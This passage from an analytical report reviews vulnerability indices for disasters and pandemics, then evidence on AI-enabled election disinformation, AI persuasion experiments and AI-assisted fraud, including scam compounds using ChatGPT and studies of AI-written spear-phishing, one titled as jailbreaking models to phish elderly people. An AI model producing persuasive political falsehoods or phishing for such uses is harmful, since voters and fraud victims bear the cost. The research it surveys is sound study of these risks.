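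Two of the models were SoVI and the CDC's index. A third used weights set by experts, who gave income per person 15.9% and lack of a car 0.9%. The last model sorted the tracts into five profiles instead of giving them an overall score. The profiles were based on which characteristics occurred together, such as many older people, nursing homes and vacant houses.

The outcomes came from the aid programme of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA):

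| Model | Residents who applied for aid | Renters with damaged belongings | Damaged homes | Property loss relative to house prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoVI | As expected | No clear link | As expected | No clear link |
| Expert weights | As expected | As expected | As expected | No clear link |
| CDC's index | No clear link | Opposite of expected | Opposite of expected | Opposite of expected |
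| Profiles | As expected | As expected | As expected | As expected |

The profiles did best, but they were tested only on whether harm differed between the five groups, which is an easier standard to meet than a steady rise in harm along a single scale. In a closer analysis, the profile for older people and special needs was clearly linked to all four outcomes, but the profile labelled "high vulnerability" was clearly linked only to property loss. The result is a good argument for looking at combinations of characteristics, but Rufat developed the method himself, and somebody else needs to repeat the test on another storm.

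Manhattan illustrates the failure of the CDC's index, which counts having no car and living in a large block of flats as signs of vulnerability. A household without a car may be unable to escape a flood in much of the rural South, but many well-off people in Manhattan have no car because they take the subway. An indicator of poverty in one place can therefore be common among wealthy residents of another.

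CDC researchers Flanagan, Hallisey and colleagues (2019) replied in *On the Validity of Validation*. They disagreed about Manhattan, arguing that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown how vulnerable people in crowded high-rise districts can be. They were also not surprised that damage was greater in less vulnerable tracts, because expensive houses tend to be near the sea, and Sandy struck the coast first.

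Their best objection concerns the outcome data. People have to apply for FEMA's aid, and poor or isolated people may find the process too difficult. If they give up, their losses go unrecorded and their neighbourhood looks resilient. Police records of fraud have the same problem when victims see no point in reporting it. Flanagan and colleagues also reported errors in the flood data, including 201 New York tracts recorded as having no flooding although FEMA's map showed flooding there. Errors like these weaken the control for the hazard, on which the whole comparison depends.

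They conceded that the index had not identified the most vulnerable people in this study, but they objected to calling it poor in general based on one storm. That is fair, and the index did predict property losses in the right direction in the southeastern counties. But Flanagan and colleagues also describe the index as applicable to all types of hazard. A single failure can undermine a claim that broad, and the makers of an index cannot blame the outcome data every time the result is bad. They could avoid this by naming in advance the outcomes the index should predict.

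### COVID-19, preparedness and trust

The COVID-19 pandemic tested national indices on a hazard that reached nearly every country within months. The Global Health Security Index was meant to show how well countries could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and it had ranked the United States first overall before the pandemic.

In a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found no meaningful link between countries' preparedness scores and either their infection rates or the share of infected people who died. But countries where people trusted their government and one another more tended to have fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. A plausible explanation is that people who trust officials are more willing to follow advice, and people who trust their neighbours expect them to follow it too. Trusting countries differ from others in many ways, however,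 so the comparison does not prove that raising trust would have prevented infections.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023), some of whom had worked on the index, later reached a more favourable conclusion about it. They compared its scores with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. After they adjusted for the age of each population and for deaths that governments had failed to report, countries with higher preparedness scores had lower death rates. Rich countries tend to score well on preparedness, but they also have more old people, whom the virus was much more likely to kill, and record deaths more completely, so preparation looks useless without these adjustments.

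The CDC's index also matched recorded harm better in the pandemic than in Hurricane Sandy. *Association of Social and Demographic Factors With COVID-19 Incidence and Death Rates* found more cases and deaths in US counties with higher scores. Crowded housing can spread a virus anywhere, whereas a storm surge reaches only the houses near the water. This supports Flanagan and colleagues' point that one disaster is not enough to judge an index, but it also suggests that a general score may work for some hazards and mislead for others.

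### The map that governments rejected

In its 2022 report, the IPCC put the number of people living in places with high vulnerability to climate change at between 3.3 and 3.6 billion. A map in the full report shows how scientists reached that number. The summary for policymakers includes the number but omits the map because, according to Climate Home's *Mapping vulnerability*, many governments' representatives considered the map too misleading and problematic.

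The map showed much of Africa in red, which meant very high vulnerability. Caribbean islands looked less vulnerable despite hurricanes and rising seas, because they had more money and infrastructure to cope. Australia looked like one of the safest places to live, although floods there had recently killed 20 people.

Much of this follows because the IPCC does not count exposure as part of vulnerability. Readers who think the map shows danger will find it absurd. Rankings based on past losses can look very different. One that Eriksen and Kelly reviewed was based on the number of people killed or otherwise affected by climate-related disasters, and it ranked Australia as the eighth most vulnerable country.

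The headline number has a different problem. It is based on national scores, so it counts either everyone in a country as vulnerable or no one. Suppose one country has 100 million people and a good score, another has 50 million people and a bad score, and 30 million people in each could not cope with a disaster. This method counts the 50 million people in the second country as vulnerable. The correct figure is 60 million, and the count includes 20 million people who could cope and misses 30 million who could not. The IPCC acknowledges that countries with low vulnerability contain highly vulnerable groups. Its number is therefore an estimate of how many people live in fragile places, and journalists should not report it as the number of vulnerable people.

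Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute told Climate Home that defining vulnerability is a political question, and that "indices can tell you whatever you want them to tell you". He is right about the politics, especially when rich countries may use the results to decide who gets money for adaptation, but his second claim goes too far. An assessor can choose indicators and weights that make almost any country look good. Comparing the scores with later harm, such as deaths in the next flood, limits how far an index can misrepresent vulnerability, because the assessor doesn't control that harm.

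### What an index is good for

Eriksen and Kelly found that researchers had neglected this kind of verification. They compared five national studies of vulnerability, three of which ranked countries. Only five countries appeared in the top 20 of at least two rankings, and only Cambodia appeared in all three. Some disagreement was inevitable because the studies covered different sets of countries. But a government seeking to fund the most vulnerable countries could have justified very different lists, depending on which ranking it used.

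Eriksen and Kelly also criticised what the studies measured. Of the 38 measures they counted across the five studies, 19 concerned the environment and access to resources such as food and water. Only three concerned institutions, and all three came from one study. Most of the 38 described a condition at one moment, such as infant mortality, without showing what had produced it. Eriksen and Kelly recommended measuring the processes that make people vulnerable, and cited earlier suggestions for indicators of change, such as shifts in a country's terms of trade or an escalating conflict.

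This recommendation can conflict with the demand for validation. Infant mortality may predict disaster deaths very well, because both are high where health services are weak. But a vaccination campaign could halve infant mortality without making anyone safer in a flood. An indicator that predicts harm can help a government decide where to act, but the government also needs indicators of causes to decide what to do. Causes are harder to measure, and the link between a process such as political exclusion and the losses in one disaster may be too indirect to show up in a regression.

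Hinkel (2011), in *Indicators of vulnerability and adaptive capacity*, was more sceptical. He argued that talk of "measuring" vulnerability is misleading because nobody can observe it, and that people use indicators for purposes they do not suit, such as setting targets for emission cuts, allocating adaptation money, checking whether adaptation policies work, and raising awareness. He accepted one purpose, identifying vulnerable people, communities or regions, but thought indicators could do this only at a local scale, where the assessor can define the system narrowly and has enough data on past harm to show that the indicators are relevant.

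Hinkel's conclusion counts against INFORM and national fragility scores, but it may be too strict. The IPCC's comparison of deaths suggests that national indicators can at least distinguish the most vulnerable countries from the least vulnerable. An aid agency that has to divide its budget between countries also cannot wait for a perfect method, and a published index is easier to challenge than an official's private judgement. Still, the evidence supports Hinkel's objection to precise rankings. The results from Hurricane Sandy also suggest that a local scale is not enough by itself, since the CDC's index had data for every neighbourhood and still correlated with harm in the wrong direction.

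The town council that surveys its residents about phone scams comes closer to what he had in mind. The survey covers one hazard and one population, and the council has a specific reason to think that people with nobody to ask will lose more. It can test this by recording who loses money over the following year, including people who never tell the police.

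## AI-enabled disinformation: which social conditions change the damage

Damage from disinformation is harder to measure than damage from fraud, where victims can usually say how much money they lost. An assessor therefore has to decide what counts as damage before asking which societies disinformation harms most.

### Five outcomes, unevenly measured

Suppose a fake video shows a candidate taking a bribe. A voter may see it, believe it, send it to her sister, or change her vote. She may also learn that it was fake and then refuse to believe a real video of another politician taking a bribe. These outcomes can occur separately. She could share the video as a joke without believing it, or believe it and still vote as she had intended.

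International surveys measure exposure by asking people whether they have recently come across made-up stories. People who believed a made-up story will not report it. However, *The affinity between anti-establishment reality perceptions and estimated misinformation*, which draws on a survey of 3,619 people, suggests that news users overestimate how much false information they encounter.

Experiments have measured changes in opinion much better, but they usually measure opinions about policies and candidates rather than belief in a particular falsehood. Evidence on sharing and voting comes mostly from what people say they would do. Loss of trust in true information seems to have the least evidence, although a simple test would be to show people accurate reports before and after a campaign and count how many they reject.

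Some damage fits none of these categories. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that election misinformation increasingly leads to threats of violence against election officials. If an official resigns after such a threat, the misinformation has done damage even if no voter changed sides.

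### Seven conditions that should matter

The best-known contextual assessment of this harm is *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, by Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020). They reviewed earlier research and chose seven national conditions that should help false stories spread.

| Condition | Why it should increase vulnerability | Main measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polarisation | Partisans believe and share stories that suit their side, and distrust fact-checkers | Experts' ratings of divisions in society and in online media |
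| Populist communication | Populists and partisan disinformation both divide people into an honest "us" and a lying "them" | Populist parties' votes; leaders' speeches |
| Low trust in news | People turn to alternative sources, some of which spread falsehoods | Surveys |
| Weak public service media | People know less about public affairs, and commercial channels face less pressure to compete on quality | Public television's audience share and funding |
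| Fragmented audiences | People who see a false story are less likely to see a correction | Share of people using the most popular outlet |
| Large advertising market | A false story can earn more from clicks | Number of people online |
| Heavy social media use | Rumours reach many people who share without checking | Use of social media to find and share news |

The study sorted Western democracies into three groups by their scores. Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom formed a resilient group. Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain formed a polarised and more vulnerable one. The United States was in a group of its own and looked the most vulnerable, with a huge market, weak public broadcasting and little trust in the news. The groups contain only 17 of the 18 countries the study is supposed to cover,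 and France is missing.

Humprecht and colleagues tested the framework by checking whether the seven conditions predicted how many people in each country reported seeing made-up stories. Together, the conditions explained 83% of the variation among 18 countries. This is weaker support for the framework than the figure suggests, because with so few countries, seven sets of random numbers would be expected to explain about 40%.

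Low trust in news, heavy social media use and a large market were clearly linked to more reported exposure to disinformation. But people who distrust the news are probably quicker to call a true story made up, so distrust could increase reported exposure without increasing actual exposure. The result for market size depends heavily on the United States, the only very large market in the sample. Polarisation and fragmented audiences were linked to less reported exposure, the opposite of the prediction, but neither result was statistically significant.

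Humprecht and colleagues attribute these two results to the weakness of self-reports. When they used experts' ratings of how much disinformation governments and parties spread, both conditions had the expected relationship with disinformation. However, the seven conditions now explained only 40% of the variation, about as much as seven sets of random numbers would. Only populism and social media use were clearly linked to disinformation, and the link with populism may be partly circular. If a country's populist politicians often make false claims, it will score high on both populism and disinformation.

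### Later tests, and the trouble with trust

In a follow-up, Humprecht, Esser and colleagues surveyed people in Belgium, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States about their willingness to spread disinformation. Most of the factors that mattered differed by country. Extreme political views weakened resilience in some countries and low education in others. Heavy social media use, use of alternative media and support for populist parties mattered across countries. If these results are right, an index that uses the same weights for every country will give some countries the wrong score.

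Chan and colleagues (2024) applied the framework on other continents, but again used people's own perception of how much misinformation they encountered. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* provided a more revealing test, adding Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Poland had the highest trust in the media of the four, and this counted in its favour under the original framework. But the party in government at the time had turned the public broadcaster into a channel for its own propaganda, so trusting that broadcaster made people easier to mislead.

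Measuring the size of a shared news audience raises the same problem. About 60% of Hungarians got news from RTL Klub, a foreign-funded channel that stressed its independence from the government. A large shared audience helps limit the damage from disinformation when the channel is independent, but the indicator would not change if the government took the channel over.

The researchers therefore added two indicators, one for civil society and one for media capture (control of the media by political elites). Poland and Hungary then formed their own group at the vulnerable end. Portugal moved from the polarised group to one of the resilient ones, which suggests that the groups depend partly on the choice of countries and indicators.

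Media capture was clearly linked to more reported exposure, while civil society had no clear link. The estimates also imply that where politicians control the media, more trust goes with less reported exposure to made-up stories. This could mean that people who trust a propaganda channel fail to notice its falsehoods, which would fit the researchers' argument, or that trust protects them. Self-reports can't distinguish the two explanations, and a model with ten predictors and 20 countries has little power to do so.

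### How far AI can move opinions

Experiments avoid the problem of exposure by making sure that everyone sees the message. In the terms of an outcome assessment, they measure sensitivity.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first.

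Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with an AI model were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from interaction in the United States, so the size of this advantage remains uncertain. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to the individual, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of less than half a point. Fears of propaganda designed for each voter's personality therefore look exaggerated, at least for these models.

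The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But pressing models for more facts made them less accurate. For a version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A campaign that asks a model for as much evidence as possible can therefore spread falsehoods without meaning to.

Newer models are strong persuaders by human standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive than every group, beating the debaters by 4.6 points in the first experiment. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments did clearly better than AI. When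 AI had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it tied with those who had received extra coaching.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. This is a problem for any defence that relies on people's judgement, such as a campaign telling voters to watch out for lies.

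The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. In the 2025 experiments, about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. A conversation in the last week of a campaign is therefore likely to matter much more than one several months earlier.

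### Why Americans moved less than Canadians and Poles

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on real elections in three countries. The researchers randomly assigned voters to chat with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, then asked the voters how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares voters whose chatbot supported a candidate with voters whose chatbot supported the rival.

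| Election | Candidate | Increase in stated support, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
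| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These results are nearly the reverse of what one might expect from the Humprecht framework. Opinions shifted least in the United States, supposedly the most vulnerable country, and about three times as much in resilient Canada. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments differed in year and design, and the Polish estimates are imprecise. But a likely explanation is that most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump.

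Lin and colleagues also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which few voters probably had firm views. Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reports that the effects there reached double digits on a 100-point scale. How easily voters are persuaded can vary by question within the same country, so a single national score for susceptibility makes little sense.

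Polarisation may therefore reduce one kind of damage and increase another, because a committed partisan is hard to win over to the other side but may readily believe and share a false story about it. In the American experiment, the chatbots increased supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about two points, mostly among people who had not already been certain to vote.

In Canada too, the chatbot supporting Poilievre was less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid facts and evidence. It raised participants' stated support for him by 2.5 points from before to after the conversation, compared with 7.2 points without that instruction. In all three countries, though, models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

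None of these experiments recorded an actual vote. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Real propagandists would hide that intent, which might make them more effective.

### A propaganda site that adopted AI

In December 2023, journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DCWeekly.org as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site's operators began to use AI. Output doubled after the change, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the articles were no less credible or persuasive than before.

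This is good evidence that AI made propaganda cheaper to produce, although a before-and-after comparison of one site cannot rule out other reasons for the growth, such as a bigger budget. It is much weaker evidence of damage, because a site can double its articles without doubling its readers.

Disinformation operations can reach readers by placing stories in outlets that already have them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation, reported by OpenAI in October 2026, that used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them. The weakness was probably in newsrooms, where an editor may not have time to phone a new contributor. None of the seven conditions is a direct measure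 of this weakness.

### Three elections

In Romania, Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the result after the president released intelligence files describing a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. According to the files, the campaign mainly used networks of accounts and paid influencers, which can work with little or no AI. Many voters also wanted a candidate like him. When Romania repeated the election in May 2025 without Georgescu, another hard-right candidate, George Simion, won the first round comfortably before losing the run-off.

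Moldova's pro-European governing party kept its majority in September 2025, despite what the authorities described as a large Russian campaign of disinformation and vote-buying. Moldova is poorer than Romania, and many of its people follow Russian-language media, so a general index of fragility could easily have ranked it as more vulnerable. But its government had faced a similar campaign the year before and had time to prepare. One election can't show whether the preparation worked or whether most voters had already decided. AI also does little to help with vote-buying, which requires cash and people to hand it out.

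AI played a more visible role in the US midterms of November 2026, much of it domestic. Before the vote, the Wesleyan Media Project, an American research project that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) lists examples, including one that showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards celebrating the attacks of 11 September. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in making American elections look bad, but the count is Wesleyan's. The count covers advertisements that campaigns paid for, not all of which are deceptive.

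In the United States, the federal cybersecurity agency, the FBI and the State Department each cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence operations with companies, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation with states and industry was weakening too. These changes clearly reduced the country's coping capacity, but their effect on voters is unknown.

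Chatbots were a partial defence against disinformation. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center between February and August 2026, popular chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves. Voters would probably get a sensible answer if they asked whether officials had rigged the voting machines, but might not if they asked whether a video was real.

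These cases differ in too many ways to show which condition changed the damage, but they do show why an assessor should record the method as well as the result. Blaming AI for Romania's annulled election would focus attention on AI models, when rules on paid influencers might have helped more.

### Are the effects too small to matter?

Sceptics argue that cheaper propaganda changes little, because people already had access to more false stories than they could read. Most people ignore politics, and those who want a false story to confirm their views can find one without AI. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election" and that experts warned deepfakes could flood voters. The Wesleyan project found only $50,000 of AI-generated advertising in that campaign.

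Reach is the sceptics' best argument. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, which makes the experimental results look enormous. But the experimenters paid people to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in both of their studies that few people may choose to have long political conversations with AI, and in the later one they add that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness. A rough calculation shows how much:

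Votes gained = voters reached × share who change their vote × share of those changes that last

Chatbots increased stated support for Harris by about two percentage points from before to after a conversation, and about a third of the effect on candidate preference lasted a month. At that rate, a covert campaign that got 1% of American voters into such a conversation a month before the election would gain about 7 votes for every 100,000 voters. The gain would still be tiny if the effect were as large as in Canada.

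This argument is much weaker if the persuader is a chatbot that people already use. In a voter survey cited by Xinhua, one in five respondents planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. If one widely used chatbot reached all such voters and favoured one candidate as strongly as the models in the experiment did, the same calculation would give about 130 votes per 100,000, enough to decide a very close election. A foreign propagandist can't easily arrange this, but the company that controls the chatbot could. There is no evidence here that any company has done so.

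Sceptics are also right that the amount of disinformation is a poor measure of the damage it does. Wang notes in *Generative Propaganda Explained* that Taiwanese security officials reportedly found over half a million China-linked posts in early 2025 that were manipulated or made with AI, but this figure does not show how many people read or believed them. The argument that disinformation was already plentiful before AI, however, applies mainly to widely spoken languages and national politics. A small-town mayoral race may never have attracted a fake news site, but now someone can make one in an afternoon. Disinformation that changes few votes can also seriously harm officials who receive threats because of it.

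If demand for disinformation matters more than supply, contextual assessment becomes more useful, because demand depends on conditions such as distrust and political division that exist before any campaign begins.

### Which indicators the evidence supports

The evidence is uneven, and the best-supported indicators are not always the obvious ones.

| Indicator | Status | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
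| Social media as a source of news | Supported | Linked to reported exposure, experts' ratings and willingness to share |
| Support for populist parties | Supported, with caution | Linked to willingness to share; the link to experts' ratings may be circular |
| How settled voters' opinions are | Supported indirectly | Persuasion was weakest in the US presidential race and strong on an unfamiliar ballot question |
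| Political control of the media | Some support | Clear link in one study of 20 countries |
| Public service media and civil society | Assumed | Good reasons, but no clear link of their own in the cross-country tests |
| Cooperation between governments and platforms | Assumed | Plausible, but no test of its effect on voters |
| Advertising market size | Assumed | The link disappeared in a European sample without the United States |
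| Trust in news | Both ways | Helps when the news is reliable and harms when it is propaganda |
| Polarisation | Both ways | May limit persuasion across party lines but help falsehoods spread within a party |
| Shared news audience | Both ways | Spreads corrections or propaganda, depending on who controls the outlet |
| Use of chatbots for election information | Both ways | Can correct conspiracy theories, but gives one supplier great reach |

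"Supported" here means that the evidence is modest. No indicator in the table has been validated against recorded changes in votes, and most of the cross-country evidence relies on what people say they have seen.

Some indicators can either raise or lower vulnerability, so an assessor needs a second piece of information to tell whether a high score is good. For trust in the news, that could be an independent rating of the outlets people trust, or a short quiz that mixes true and false headlines. A country where people believe 80% of the true headlines and 20% of the false ones is in a much better position than one where they believe 80% of both, but a survey that measures only trust in the news could give both countries the same score.

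## AI-enabled fraud: who loses money and which institutions limit the loss

Banks and police record how much money fraud victims lose. British records also show how much victims got back, so an assessor can calculate residual harm directly. But countries count fraud differently, and few of their records show whether the scammer used AI.

### What the official figures count

The table gives the latest totals for three countries. The American figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, as reported by the trade site PPC Land. The British figures come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade body, and the Singaporean figures come from the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

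| Country | Period | Losses | Change on a year earlier | Cases | What the figures cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | 1.01 million | Internet crime that victims report to the FBI |
| United Kingdom | 2025 | £1.28 billion | +4% | 4.06 million | Payment fraud that banks and payment firms confirm |
| Singapore | January–June 2026 | S$410.6 million | −17.9% | 16,821 | Scams that victims report to the police |

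These figures cannot be used to rank the countries because they cover different kinds of cases. Most of the British cases are misused cards, with an average loss of £158 that the bank nearly always refunds, and few people would report a loss like that to the FBI.

A few victims can also have a large effect on a national total. Singapore's losses fell from S$1.11 billion in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. But four cases made up S$237.9 million of the 2024 losses, according to the force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). Without them, the 2024 total would have been lower than 2025's. The 27.6% fall in the number of cases is better evidence of an improvement.

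In 2025, the first year the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately, it received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the bureau's warning that the true figures could be higher, since victims often cannot tell that AI was used. But the count could also include people who mentioned AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading scheme. AI-related complaints had an average loss of about $40,000, twice the overall average. This does not show that AI makes scams more lucrative, because $632 million of the losses came from investment scams, which tend to be large anyway.

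Nobody knows how much fraud goes unreported. The US Federal Trade Commission's upper estimate of fraud losses for 2024 is nearly twelve times what the FBI recorded that year, though it also includes offline fraud. In a trial in Singapore, police gave banks a list of scammers' accounts, and the banks found at least one more unreported account for each one on the list.

### Contact: whom scammers approach

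AI makes it cheaper for scammers to reach potential victims and lets them work in languages they do not speak. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of whom had been trafficked and forced to work there. The compounds specialise in romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone over weeks and then sells them a fake cryptocurrency investment. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies.

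The insiders also said they used the first few conversations to choose their targets. They asked about work, family and investments, and dropped anyone who had little money or seldom replied. Lonely people were more promising targets. Having little money gave people some protection from this kind of scam, because workers could expect to make more by spending the weeks it took on someone richer.

Cheaper AI could remove that protection. The insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than AI models, and Gressel and colleagues found no compound that had automated the whole scam. That may not last, since AI can already run simple text scams for a few cents. A romance scam, however, takes far more conversation.

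At this step, the most important social condition is how easily strangers can reach people. In the UK, 66% of scams in which the victim authorises the payment start online. Another 17% start by phone or text, but these involve larger losses on average and account for 28% of the money lost. Singapore's telephone companies blocked more than 70 million potential scam calls in the first half of 2026, and scams that began with a phone call fell by 49%. Over the same period, cases on Carousell, an online marketplace, rose by 17%. Some scammers may have moved there, but total cases still fell, so blocking calls probably prevented some scams.

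### Deception: what the experiments measured

Most experiments on AI-written scams measure clicks. Researchers send harmless imitations of phishing emails and count how many people open the link.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment, which divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% for generic phishing emails, 54% for personalised emails written by human experts, 54% for personalised emails produced entirely by AI, and 56% for those AI produced with human help. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same click rates.

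Emails personalised by AI and by experts did equally well, so most of the gain over generic emails seems to come from the personalisation itself. AI's contribution was to make it cheap. With about 25 people per group, the experiment was too small to detect a moderate difference between AI and the experts. However, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails on about 9,000 university employees and found that those written by AI were at least as effective as those written by professional communicators.

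In the newest large test, from August 2026, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to 7,700 people and found that AI-personalised ones got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). The gain is smaller than in the 2024 experiment, but the estimate is much more reliable. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, concludes that organisations should assume some accounts will be compromised and limit what an intruder can do with them.

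In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The sample was small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The study had no younger participants and no emails by human writers, so it cannot show that older people are easier to deceive or that AI deceives them better than a person would. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

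Someone who clicks on a link is still far from handing over their savings. Gressel and colleagues came closer to testing the latter in a week-long experiment with 22 people, who exchanged messages every day with two partners without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten of them (46%) and the human partner about four (18%). The human partners had only six hours of training, and the two apps were different, so the gap could be smaller with real scammers. But an AI that was only as persuasive as real scammers would still be a serious problem, because it could talk to thousands of people at once.

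People are no better at recognising fake voices. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to recordings of scam calls and did slightly worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. Those who had attended cybersecurity training got an average of 9.6 out of 16 wrong. Only about nine participants had attended, and their training was probably about emails, but the result doesn't support the idea that a general awareness course protects people from voice scams.

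### Who is deceived, and who loses most

"Vulnerable to fraud" can mean being likely to fall for a scam, likely to lose a lot, or likely to be ruined by the loss. Singapore publishes enough detail to separate the first two. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Age | Share of victims | Average loss | Approximate share of losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 or younger | 6.6% | S$2,336 | 1% |
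| 20–29 | 21.8% | S$7,498 | 8% |
| 30–49 | 36.0% | S$17,000 | 29% |
| 50–64 | 21.1% | S$32,879 | 33% |
| 65 or older | 14.4% | S$42,347 | 29% |

People aged 65 or older are 14.4% of the victims, close to their share of the population, so there is little sign here that they are deceived unusually often. But they lose about 18 times as much per case as teenagers do, partly because of the type of scam. Nearly half of the young victims fell for shopping scams, which cost S$2,160 on average, while the most common scam among the oldest victims was posing as a government official, which cost S$66,643. Older people also tend to have more savings to steal.

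The pattern is similar in the United States. People aged 60 or older reported losses of $7.7 billion to the FBI in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties, according to AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans. AARP says the older group's reported losses rose by about 60% in one year. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the increase at 37%, but the group reported $4.9 billion in 2024, which implies that AARP is right.

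Averages exaggerate the typical loss. Singapore's median was S$1,350, while the mean was about S$24,400, because 4.7% of cases involved S$100,000 or more.

The harm from a loss depends on what the victim has left and whether they can earn the money back. A 40-year-old who earns S$5,000 a month could replace S$17,000 with less than four months' pay. For a retired person who lives on S$1,500 a month, a loss of S$42,347 would equal more than two years' living costs. Somebody with no savings could miss the rent after even the median loss. The Singaporean figures do not separate victims by income, so they cannot show how often this happens. This is a serious gap, because poor victims with small losses have almost no effect on a national total.

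In 2019, Patricia Boyle and colleagues reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that older Americans with low awareness of scams were more likely to develop dementia later. This suggests that poor judgement about scams may be an early symptom of cognitive decline, which would be a problem for any defence that relies on people knowing they need help.

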